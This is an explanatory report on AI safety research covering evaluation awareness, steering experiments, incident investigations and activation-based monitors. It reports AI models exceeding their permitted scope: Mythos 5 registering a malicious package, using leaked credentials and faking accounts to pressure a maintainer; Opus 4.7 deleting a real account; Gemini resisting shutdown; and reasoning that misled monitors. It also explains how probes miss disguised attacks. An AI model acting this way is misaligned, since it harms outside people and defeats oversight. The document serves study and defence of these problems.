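A harder problem is that the vector researchers subtract may represent more than one concept. Suppose the first entry of an activation vector represents suspicion of a test, the second represents ethical caution, and the model has (2, 2). Subtracting (2, 0) removes the suspicion and leaves the caution unchanged. But if researchers subtract (2, 1), the result is (0, 1), and the model also loses half its caution. It may then misbehave in a way it never would in real use, where it would have no suspicion but all of its caution.

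Anthropic concedes that it can't definitively rule this out, but considers the explanation less likely because the pairs of prompts mention neither good nor bad behaviour and the SAE features don't seem to encode ethics. The second argument is weaker for the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content", which makes words like "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. A model also needs to recognise fraud in real use, so steering against this feature could make it more gullible in the test than it would be with customers.

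The kind of misbehaviour that appeared fits this worry. The steered model mostly complied with harmful instructions or went along with leading scenarios, and seldom pursued bad goals of its own. In one audit it had access to user data marked "do not use". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it wrote that using the data would violate the policy and then used it anyway. Steering hadn't erased its understanding of the rule, but may have weakened its tendency to obey. In the scenario with the students, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it. Anthropic says this is unusual for natural misbehaviour and could mean that steering had damaged the model's reasoning.

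Several further controls would help to separate the two explanations:

- **Situations that the model already takes to be real.** Suppressing its suspicion should change nothing there. If misbehaviour rises anyway, the vector must be doing something else.
- **Vectors for related concepts, such as caution or obedience.** If suppressing caution produces the same misbehaviour without reducing talk of tests, the original result is less convincing.
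- **Steering in the opposite direction.** If awareness suppresses bad behaviour, adding awareness should reduce it.
- **Behaviour with no moral content.** If a model formats its answers differently in tests, a loss of ethical caution can't explain why steering removes the difference.

The financial crimes test comes closest to the first of these. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in only 10% of those transcripts, and steering produced no misbehaviour. If the vectors had simply switched off the model's ethics, steering should have produced some misbehaviour. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although the model may have suspected a test without saying so, or financial crime may just be hard to elicit from it.

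Other research gives some reason to expect evaluation awareness to overlap with other concepts. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy and, separately, towards scheming. Both raised evaluation awareness by similar amounts. If steering a model towards sycophancy makes it more aware of tests, steering it away from recognising tests could plausibly also change how it treats people.

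*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B was hiding a tendency to protect itself because it recognised the test, by steering the model to be less aware of being tested and then more aware. Suppressing awareness left its self-preservation score almost unchanged. Adding awareness reduced the score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the share of answers with words suggesting awareness rose from 0.8% to 5.2%. So awareness can hide this behaviour, but it apparently wasn't doing so in the original test. Since only 0.8% of the original answers showed awareness, there may have been little for steering to suppress. Steering in both directions wouldn't work as well on Anthropic's honeypots, because Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour was already at zero and adding awareness couldn't reduce it.

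### Models whose awareness is known

Researchers could settle more of this with a model whose awareness they can observe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model organism of this kind, built by Hua and colleagues. It writes type hints (notes in Python code on what kind of value a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment, and it treats any interaction with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. Hua and colleagues showed that steering it towards deployment reduced its use of type hints. Type hints have no moral content, so weaker ethics can't explain the result. This shows that steering against awareness can work. However, the model's awareness came from a trained trigger, and success with type hints doesn't guarantee that the vectors for Sonnet 4.5 were free of other concepts.

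Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model organism that infers from ordinary clues that it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it to keep using the symbol in its answers without discussing tests or the symbol in its chain of thought. Researchers can use the symbol to see, prompt by prompt, whether the model has recognised a test.

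They tried two ways to switch the symbol on and off: adding a sentence to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the conversation) and steering with a vector from Hua and colleagues. The table shows how often the model printed the symbol.

| Prompts | No change | Told it is an evaluation | Told it isn't | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
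| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common errors | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 100.0% | 79.1% |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat, users' conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

Steering worked well when recognition was weak, but it left most of the recognition in place on MMLU and TruthfulQA, where the model was almost certain it was being tested. If Sonnet 4.5 responded similarly, Anthropic's steering may have left much of its awareness in place, and the real misalignment rate could be higher than 8%. The real rate could also be lower, if the vector weakened the model's ethics as well as its awareness. The 8% figure is therefore hard to treat as either an upper or a lower limit.

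A sentence in the prompt worked much better than steering, perhaps because this organism had learned an explicit rule about evaluations. Telling it that there was no evaluation gave it a direct reason to leave out the symbol. Steering may still be useful for commercial models, where such a sentence may look out of place because ordinary users hardly ever say that they aren't running a test. Even for the organism, the effect depended on the wording. Telling it that it was in deployment, instead of that it wasn't in an evaluation, only reduced the rate on MMLU to 98.3%.

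The organism also differs considerably from Sonnet 4.5 facing a honeypot, because it mostly reacts to exam-style questions. On a set of scenarios that tempt a model to act against its employer, it printed the symbol 0.2% of the time, and only 0.4% when told outright that it was in an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues consider such scenarios too different from its training data. The organism therefore offers little evidence about the tests that made steering necessary for Sonnet 4.5.

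It did expose a problem with one natural way of checking a steering vector, seeing whether activity along it predicts what the model does without steering. Just before the model began to reason, activity along the vector that steered the symbol best predicted the symbol no better than chance (median AUROC 0.485 over four sets of prompts), while the best of ten probes reached a median of 0.661. Anthropic had run a similar check on 1,000 answers from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among answers that never mentioned a test, its SAE features predicted misbehaviour weakly but better than chance. This supports the idea that the features matter without steering, but they explain only a small part of the differences between answers.

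### Newer models recognise more and mention less

Two measures of evaluation awareness moved in opposite directions between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Donnelly and colleagues, citing the Opus 4.6 system card, report that when AISI asked each model after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, the detection rate rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. They also report that the share of interactions in which the model spontaneously mentioned a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. System cards, including OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, typically report how often a second model finds such mentions in the chain of thought. A fall in that rate could mean that the newer model recognises fewer tests, or just that it mentions them less.

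Anthropic now also searches the activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of individual turns, 6.5% had only unspoken awareness, 0.8% had only spoken awareness, and 0.3% had both. The model therefore mentioned its suspicion in only about 4% of the turns with clear internal signs of awareness. The figures also suggest that the internal method misses a lot, because it gave a clear signal in only about a quarter of the turns where the model openly mentioned a test.

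Anthropic kept using suppression after Sonnet 4.5. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes the company looking for unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview and then studying the effect of suppressing it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the public figures mostly measure how common awareness is. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reads each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a real choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

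cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The complaint seems fair. A high score means that awareness affected some choice, but a reader also needs to know whether the model would have behaved worse without it, which is what the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 tried to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

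The effect can be large in the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one line in one environment. But the experiment needed no access to activations, and it shows that a model's score can change greatly depending on what the model is told about the test.

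The effect isn't always this large. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing spoken awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. They also cite Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that steering awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and in different directions, depending on the model. A correction estimated on one model therefore can't be applied to another.

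### Making the tests more realistic

Anthropic treated the Sonnet 4.5 results mainly as an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. Its automated auditor, an AI system that invents scenarios and plays them out with the model, had written some clumsy ones. In a test for political flattery, the simulated user kept stating a strong opinion and then switching to the opposite view as soon as Claude disagreed. Claude replied that people don't change their minds like this and that it was probably being tested.

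Anthropic added a second model to reject any step that hints at a test more than the scenario requires. This reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. Unlike steering, this method leaves the tested model unchanged, so the intervention can't have caused any misbehaviour by altering the model. But a realistic test may still contain clues that no person would notice, and if the model recognises them without saying so, the testers will wrongly conclude that it was unaware of the test. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model recognised them so often that the company didn't trust the outcome.

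*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats steering as a complement to realistic tests, because those are so hard to write. Steering can also help improve the tests. If suppressing a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour on a test, that test probably needs to be more realistic. A more realistic test leaves less suspicion to suppress, so researchers can use weaker steering, which should do less damage. Anthropic proposed something similar when it suggested repeating the steering experiments to get feedback on the quality of its tests. Checking tests seems a better use for steering than estimating a misalignment rate, because researchers can notice that a test is unreliable without knowing the correct score.

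Researchers still have no settled way to confirm that a steered model behaves in tests as the model would in real use. For minor faults, they could compare the two directly. When Anthropic's staff tried out Sonnet 4.5 for programming, a monitor checked about 10% of its actions and found that it very rarely did things like writing code with weaker security settings than intended. If a steered model did this at a similar rate in tests, that would be some evidence that steering works. For blackmail or the destruction of evidence, researchers have almost nothing to compare with because real opportunities are rare. A company could stage one, but that would be another test the model might recognise.

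## Explaining why a model misbehaved

In incidents that became known in 2026, several Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. They wrote in their chains of thought that these systems were part of the exercise, so they seemed to have mistaken a real situation for an invented one. The concern with honeypots is the reverse, that a model will recognise an invented situation. Anthropic then had to work out whether the models had believed what they wrote.

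Google DeepMind describes the general task as deciding whether a model that did something harmful was "scheming" in pursuit of a hidden aim or just "confused". The remedy depends on the answer, as with the coding model's security hole. Developers who want to take a drastic step, such as withdrawing a product, also need evidence that will persuade reluctant colleagues. This evidence is easy to find when a model misbehaves constantly, but a model that misbehaves rarely and avoids detection may leave nothing conclusive.

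One way to test an explanation is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour goes away.

### Shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Some models interfered with the shutdown script and kept working, which looked like self-preservation. DeepMind's interpretability team studied the behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro and began by reading its chain of thought, where the model wrote about finishing the problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. The prompt had left it unclear which instruction took priority. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, the model stopped resisting.

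A model that cared a lot about surviving would have had little reason to give in because of one sentence. A model that cared only slightly, or suspected that someone was watching, might have given in, so the study doesn't show that Gemini would never resist shutdown for other reasons. But it explains this behaviour well without looking at activations. Google DeepMind calls the study an initial attempt on an easier version of the problem.

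### Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Claude Mythos 5 also gave an innocent explanation for its behaviour, but this one held up much less well when researchers tested it. The model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. By its 30th action (a command or other tool use), it had reached the real internet.

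The model then read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a particular Python package. Nobody had registered a package of that name on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. So Mythos 5 decided to register the name, upload malicious code and wait for the target to install it. Getting an account took more than a thousand actions, as the model tried many email providers and searched for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. One machine leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the firm's live database.

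Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, treated this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic suspected motivated reasoning but hadn't settled whether the models had knowingly disregarded the evidence. In its fuller assessment in September, Anthropic regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

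For that assessment, the researchers read the chain of thought, interrupted copies of the run to ask the model questions, re-ran the model from edited transcripts, and examined its activations. They trust the first two methods most because researchers have the most experience interpreting their results.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as simulated in 72%, and in the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real.

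Part of this gap is reasonable. The evaluators had told the original model that it had no internet access, which the fresh copies didn't know, so it had reason to be harder to convince. But it never tested its assumption systematically in almost 1,900 actions. At one point it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next thoughts it noted that uploading malicious code to the real PyPI would be wrong, then said it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

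The model's answers to questions also changed in a suspicious way. Shortly after it committed to the upload, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems, but by action 250 only about 15% did. When the researchers told the model that its answer was a private note, acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%. When it admitted a small chance of harm, such as 10%, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

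The researchers then applied the test that had settled the Gemini case. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. The researchers edited the evidence and re-ran the model many times from just before it committed to the upload. With stronger evidence that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which the model acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one run, it wrote that this looked like the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

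This behavior doesn't fit "scheming" or "confused" very well. A merely confused model should have changed course when its stated belief changed. But Anthropic found no aim beyond the exercise, no attempt to hide evidence and no explicit awareness of being dishonest. It settled on describing the behavior as reckless and as biased reasoning, which means reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

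The model's own earlier actions seem to have been part of the cause. When the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of re-runs. This fell to 40% when three more turns of the model's own activity followed the reminder. However, these re-runs all start from a transcript in which the model is already partway into the misbehavior, so they can overstate how likely it would be to misbehave from scratch.

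### Two other models with different explanations

The same approach gave different answers for two other models. The first, an internal research model, had a target machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for the machine and reached the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into a neighbouring company's system, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. The second model, Claude Opus 4.7, found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It knew the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, so it downloaded user data and deleted an account.

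| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened in the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the target was real | Still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Research model | Nothing | Backed off within ten turns in 5.5% |
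| Research model | Replaced the real company's details with fake ones | Never backed off |
| Research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Always backed off |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted against the real company in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access wasn't permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
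| Opus 4.7 | Added a firm note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Permission was the important factor for Opus 4.7, which rarely considered whether it had permission but responded when told that it didn't. The research model apparently carried on partly because it had no way to give up. In every re-run where the researchers gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command within four turns of finding its target dead. A fourth incident began after an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort an impossible task and the command failed.

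It is also hard to tell from the 5.5% figure what a model would have done over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten turns, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within the next 200 turns (1 − 0.945²⁰). If the decisions depend on each other, a model that carries on once may carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

### What the activations added

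The evidence so far comes from what the models wrote and did, so it can't easily show whether Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. To look for such doubts, the researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary text. They also used a template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word.

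In sentences where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the T-lens showed a raised signal for words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The model also described the environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions gave some indication that things were real, although the model had written nothing like that nearby.

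The T-lens difference is small, and the 19% is hard to judge without the rate for a run in a truly simulated environment. "Real" is also ambiguous. When the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout of the payments company Stripe, the NLA described a real Stripe page that had just loaded. "Real" here could reflect doubt about the simulation, or only that the page had loaded properly.

The researchers also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the NLA may simply have described the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. With the research model, the researchers found signs of rationalising in 10 of 210 answers that ended in continuing, and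 no reliable signs in answers where the model acknowledged a real target and stopped. This comparison is a useful control, but it doesn't rule out that the NLA was only describing the text, because the answers that ended in stopping weren't arguing for continuing.

Anthropic calls the white-box results inconclusive on their own and says they "weakly" suggest a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. That seems right. The results agree with the answers to the follow-up questions, but the judgement that the model was biased and reckless would stand without them. Anthropic had been more confident in the Mythos 5 system card, where it reported that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware, while taking its occasional reckless actions, that they were transgressive.

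### The UK AISI incident

Mythos 5 did something similar in tests run by AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In August, AISI still didn't know when the model had realised it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

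AISI's own investigators studied this question in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a routine feature of long tasks called compaction. When a transcript gets too long, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The investigators edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

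With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the investigators then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also showed a gap between their answers and their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't check this without knowing more about how Anthropic trained the model.

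They also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but plenty of human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested.

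We would expect motivated reasoning to produce one-sided errors, since a model that was simply bad at weighing evidence should make mistakes in both directions. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the maintainer was real and most arguments for that conclusion would have been valid anyway. The continued attacks after 16 edits are stronger evidence of motivated reasoning.

### What Anthropic did with the explanations

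The investigations led Anthropic to change its training and testing. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early training environments that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without them. It released the version without them because staff found it more usable and its test results were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. On a test of biased reasoning scored from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with a broader set of such environments averaged about 2.8. The company found no single root cause in training, but it has expanded this kind of training and added impossible hacking exercises to its pre-release tests.

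It also learned that written reasoning can mislead monitors as well as people. One of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when the researchers showed it only the actions. But the reasoning helped in the research model's case, because the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it caused.

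These lessons came mostly from transcripts, re-runs and training experiments. Orgad and colleagues' standard would require a decision that depended on the activations, and it is hard to name one here.

### When the reasoning isn't written down

The case for examining a model's internals gets stronger if its written reasoning becomes less informative, as Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. If a model decides on an action without writing about it, an investigator has no sentence to read or edit.

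Developers can also damage the evidence by accident. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning instead of its actual reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid such training, but found that several misconfigurations had caused it in a fraction of its runs.

Outside investigators sometimes get only a summary of a model's reasoning, written by a second model. According to The Record, the model that summarised Mythos 5's reasoning for AISI appeared to refuse partway through, saying it wouldn't assist with plans involving social engineering. AISI took this as supporting evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. This evidence is odd because the refusal shows how the summariser interpreted the plan, but very little about why Mythos 5 had one. Järviniemi and colleagues had the full reasoning for their later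 investigation.

### Turning activations into words

Activation oracles are one of three kinds of tool for recovering what a model hasn't written. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations and a plain-English question as input and outputs an answer. Researchers train it on questions with known answers. An investigator could then give it a model's activations from just before an attack and ask whether that model represented the company as real.

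Researchers mostly score oracles by whether they help recover something known, such as the behaviours planted in the AuditBench models. An oracle can invent content, because it answers fluently whether or not the activations contain the answer. A question like "Why is the model hiding its doubts?" makes this worse, since it assumes there are doubts to hide.

An NLA doesn't need a question, and researchers can score it on any activation by how accurately its second model rebuilds that activation. They can do this even when nobody knows the model's actual reasoning, which is a big advantage in an incident. But the score doesn't penalise invented details that leave the reconstruction just as good. In its incident assessment, Anthropic therefore counted a rationalisation signal only if it covered at least ten tokens of an answer in at least three of five NLA runs. This removes one-off inventions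 but not mistakes that the NLA makes every time.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces single words instead of descriptions. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which show how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many Jacobians, from different token positions in many texts, into one linear map per layer. Researchers apply the map to an activation vector from the middle of the network and read off the words that score highest.

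Anthropic reported in October 2026 that this average has a problem because some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. Suppose that raising one activation slightly raises the score for "real" by 2 times the increase at one position and by 2.2 times at another, but lowers it by 9 times at a noisy third. The average is (2 + 2.2 − 9)/3 = −1.6, so the lens would treat the activation as evidence against "real". Without the noisy position, the average is 2.1.

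An improved version, the J++ lens, groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly remove the clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also uses a different method for tracing influence back through the network and filters out spurious words at the end. It is still one linear map per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens.

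In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did. For example, a model that has to name the language of the country whose capital is Lima should represent "Peru" on the way to "Spanish". This test works because researchers already know what the intermediate step should be. They have no known answer for why Mythos 5 attacked a security firm, so they can't check an explanation of the attack in the same way. Anthropic also describes the work as preliminary, like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

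A lens only ranks words, so it leaves less room for a made-up explanation than an oracle or an NLA does. However, investigators can still invent one when they interpret those words. If "real" scores highly while a model is writing about a simulated website, the word might reflect doubt about the simulation or a comparison between the simulated site and a real one.

### Finding the step that mattered

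All three tools read activations at chosen tokens, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it acts. Researchers whom the DeepMind team supervised developed a way to find the important ones, which they call thought anchors. They treat each sentence of the chain of thought as a step that depends on the steps before it. To measure how much a sentence matters, they re-run the model, say 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compare how often each set reaches a given outcome:

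importance = P(outcome | reasoning including the sentence) − P(outcome | reasoning before the sentence)

Suppose a model in a hacking exercise writes, "This server must belong to the organisers." Investigators re-run the model 100 times from just before that sentence and 100 times from just after it. The model attacks the server in 35 of the first set and 80 of the second. The sentence's importance is the difference between these rates, 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. The standard error is about √(0.35·0.65/100 + 0.80·0.20/100) ≈ 0.06, so the effect is much too large to be chance. If another sentence raised the rate from 35% to 40%, the investigators would need far more re-runs to be sure that it mattered.

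The method doesn't need activations, although it can show researchers where to use tools that do. It has a weakness when a model's reasoning is biased. If the model tends to produce excuses, re-runs from before the sentence will often contain another excuse that has the same effect. The attack rate will then be similar with or without the sentence, so the sentence will look unimportant. Researchers could correctly conclude that this particular excuse made little difference, but they would still need to find out why the model produces excuses.

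The Google DeepMind team thinks the field has badly neglected reasoning models. Most mechanistic methods explain one forward pass, the computation that produces a single token. A model writes a chain of thought by repeating this computation, each time drawing a token at random from the resulting probabilities and adding it to the text. Many tools rely on derivatives, which can't be carried through the random draw. Re-running the model from an earlier point often produces completely different text, and editing a thought can put the model in a situation it would never have reached by itself. The team hopes investigators can find a few important forward passes and study only those, but doesn't yet know how to do this without losing something that matters.

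The incidents that Anthropic investigated were longer still, with runs lasting between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. In the main run, Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, and compaction replaced most of its context twice. After the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging real-world effects jumped from near zero to about 40%, so what the model believed depends on which point in the run is examined. The momentum effect also suggests that part of the cause lay in the run's accumulated history, so analyzing any single forward pass is unlikely to explain the behavior fully.

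Long transcripts also give a tool many chances to be wrong. If an NLA produced a false sign of guilt at one token in 10,000, a transcript of a million tokens would contain about 100 for an investigator to find. Agreement between two tools helps, and Anthropic gives more weight to concepts that both the NLA and the T-lens indicate. But both read the same activations, so the subject of the text could show up in both and look like a belief. Running the same exercise in an environment that really is simulated would show how often the tools wrongly indicate "real". Even if a tool passed this check, the doubts it detected might not have influenced what the model did next.

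## Monitors that read a model's activations

Investigators of the Mythos 5 incidents already knew which transcripts to read. A company that wants to stop such an incident has to check every conversation as it happens, and a popular model may have millions a day. The monitor must therefore use very little compute per conversation and rarely raise a false alarm. Probes easily meet the compute requirement, but their accuracy depends heavily on what developers want to detect.

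### What a probe costs

The obvious way to monitor a model is to have a second language model read everything. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost of running the product if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe avoids most of this cost because the main model has already computed the activations to write its answer. The only extra work is calculating w·h + b.

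A linear probe needs far less computation to score a token than a second language model would. For a model with 70 billion parameters and activation vectors of 8,192 entries, the probe multiplies 8,192 pairs of numbers and adds up the results, which takes about 16,000 operations. A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so a second model of the same size would need about 140 billion operations, or about 8.5 million times as many.

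In practice, developers use larger probes and smaller monitor models, but the probes still need far less computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

### Detecting dangerous requests

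Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that checked users' requests and Claude's answers for help with biological or other weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, instead trained probes on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. The training data was about 70,000 AI-written prompts, half of which sought information about bioweapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, many disguised in ways that didn't appear in the training data. The best probes added almost no compute and did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% of the main model's compute, but worse than one that used 9%.

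The simplest kind of probe, which averages over all the tokens in a prompt, did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. A long prompt may contain only one dangerous passage, and the average drowns it out. The researchers had more success with a moving average:

m_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · m_(t−1)

Here s_t is the probe's score at token t, m starts at zero, and the prompt's final score is the highest value that m reaches. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The plain average is about 0.06, but the moving average climbs to almost 0.9. Only the moving average would trigger an alarm set at 0.5.

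The moving average has the opposite weakness. With the same numbers, two stray tokens in a row that score 0.9 raise m to about 0.69, and a prompt of a million tokens has many places where this could happen. Kramár and colleagues measured both problems while building probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their data included prompts of around 900,000 tokens, mostly software code.

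| Monitor | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
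| The probe that the team selected | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

The selected probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It was trained only on short prompts but did nearly as well on long ones as the probe trained on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The activations from a million tokens take up so much memory that the team had to keep moving them on and off the chips.

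When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%. The probe did better on harmless cybersecurity questions, such as how a famous data breach happened, flagging 7% of them compared with Flash's 14%. Some errors of this kind are probably unavoidable, since defenders and attackers ask similar questions.

The best results came from combining the probe with Flash, which decides only when the probe's score is neither very high nor very low. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Google now runs probes informed by this work in its public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets and could differ in real use.

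### Anthropic's production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* does report figures from real traffic. In this system, which Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe reads activations from all layers while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

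In December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The extra compute was about 1%, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

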